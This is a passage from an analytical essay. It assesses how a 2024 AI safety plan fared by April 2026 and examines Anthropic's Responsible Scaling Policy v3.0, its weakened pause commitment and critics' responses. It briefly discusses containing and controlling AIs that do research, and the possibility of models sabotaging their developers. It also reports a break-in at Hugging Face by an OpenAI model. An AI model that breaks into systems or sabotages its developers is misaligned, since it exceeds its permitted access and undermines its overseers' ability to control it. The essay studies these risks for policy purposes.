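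2. Get useful work from AI. Developers would build systems that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and find ways to align or control them. The methods didn't have to work on much stronger systems.
3. Use that work to solve the remaining technical and policy problems before the time ran out.

People put the least effort into planning the last step, and many hoped to improvise it. To support the plan, they invested heavily in Anthropic, tests for dangerous abilities, and practical methods for existing models. They also did early work on ambitious research, such as interpretability, that AI systems might later take much further. One commenter called this the plan of a single group, based around the research centre Constellation, and said others had worked to keep different plans possible.

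The table compares what happened by April 2026, mostly according to the series, with a judgment about what each part is still worth.

| Part of the plan | What had happened by April 2026 | What it is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to pause | Most companies' policies were weaker than hoped, and Anthropic had loosened its own | Little as a way to buy time |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Companies used them, but results near the thresholds were unclear | Useful to regulators and the public even without a pause |
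| Methods for aligning and controlling current models | They worked on more capable models than some had expected | Useful under almost any plan |
| Ambitious technical research | No large breakthrough | Uncertain, and more if AI can take it over |
| Investment in Anthropic | Its models had caught up with OpenAI's | Depends heavily on how Anthropic behaves |

The step meant to buy time failed. Companies' promises turned out weaker than the plan required, and the US government became less willing to regulate. AI also progressed fast enough that *Have we already lost?* could not rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. The later steps therefore had less time than planned.

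The rest kept some value. A method that makes today's models behave better helps users and developers whether or not anyone pauses. *Have we already lost?* notes that government testing institutes and company safety teams also survived, and that many grew. Tests lost more of their value, because one of their main purposes had been to show when a company should stop. In general, the parts that had a use of their own lost the least. A funder building a connected portfolio could favour such parts as insurance when the choice is otherwise close.

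The favourable verdict on current methods is now slightly out of date. It rested partly on models being bad at covert action and not having tried to sabotage their developers. Three months later the Hugging Face break-in came to light. The OpenAI model responsible wasn't trying to sabotage its developer, but that is little reassurance if a plan relies on containing AIs that do research.

The plan also made the field's bets less varied. The writer estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that AI safety no longer exists truly independently of the company. Commenters called this an exaggeration, pointing to many other organisations and to work on policy and public opinion. One found the claim more plausible for technical research, where the most worrying behaviour often doesn't appear in the small models that outsiders can study. If Anthropic is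 wrong about an important question, or commercial pressure distorts its judgment, much of that research could go wrong at once.

This account comes from one person, who says they put it together very quickly, and it can't show how a field with separate targets would have done over the same two years. It also can't show that joint planning itself caused the failure, because the plan's first step depended on companies keeping promises that their rivals had not made. That step would have been just as fragile as a separate target.

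### A promise that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause depended partly on its competitors, although it looked like something one company could carry out alone. From 2023 the company described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been conditional. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if competitors were not matching them.

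But the change reversed the starting point. Before, Anthropic began with strong requirements for future models and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place. An appendix to the policy sets out what the company will do about competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
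|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

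"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It means a model could replace or greatly speed up top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

If even one close competitor is careless, Anthropic has no commitment to delay. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all four meet it is only 41%, and even then Anthropic may lack strong evidence that they have. The commitment is therefore weakest in a close race with many companies, which is also when restraint would be most useful.

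### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on all developers. If it paused while others went ahead, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

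This is plausible but not certain. In Gan's model, a drastic slowdown by one company lowered the risk, though much less than a common rule would. But the model's companies were identical. A pause helps less if the most careful company is the one pausing, and it could do harm if rivals see an opportunity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy change, thinks some of them would.

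The company had also run into the measurement problem. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it faced a long period of uncertainty, in which a pause would be expensive and might look like a false alarm.

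Some of the safeguards the old policy seemed to require were also beyond what any one company could provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky gives a less obvious reason, which is that the promise put pressure on the company's own risk assessments. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and done the public little good. Karnofsky doesn't think staff made unreasonable judgments, but he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the line. Measuring a model's risks and having the power to block it normally support each other, but a company that does both has a reason to measure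 badly. An outside evaluator that the company didn't choose or pay would have less reason to.

The old policy may also have drawn effort away from other subgoals. Security staff concentrated on stopping anyone from copying a model's weights, and Karnofsky worries that they neglected many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Pursuing one target without comparing it with the others can cause this problem, but so can a badly designed joint plan.

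### What the critics say

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. He also records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had never trusted the policy and wrote that anyone who had would feel betrayed. One critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees calling the old policy an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause, but thinks such a promise was never a good idea.

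The loss of trust could damage other subgoals. To coordinate, states and companies have to believe one another's promises, and revising a promise under pressure makes the next one less convincing. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But a promise that Anthropic was never going to keep might have misled regulators into thinking they could leave the problem to the companies. Karnofsky hopes regulators will now see that they can't, though they might equally conclude that the companies aren't committed to what they recommend.

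The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. Williams and Freund came to see the change more positively after studying these measures, and think it better to admit a limit than to leave in place a promise that nobody will honour. They note that the company still chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. It could also have committed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget to its safety goals, and that commitment wouldn't depend on rivals. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May, so the details are still changing.

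As with the 2024 plan, parts of the old policy were valuable even without a pause. To meet its own requirements, Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and the idea influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that regulators find it much easier to require what companies already do.

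That approach may steadily improve the safeguards that companies can adopt while staying competitive, but it leaves out restraint that would make them lose their position in the race. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes it can't slow down alone, then by its own logic it must campaign harder for rules that would slow everyone. Other critics go further and accuse the company of treating competition as a fixed fact while its chief executive publicly plays down the possibility of a pause.
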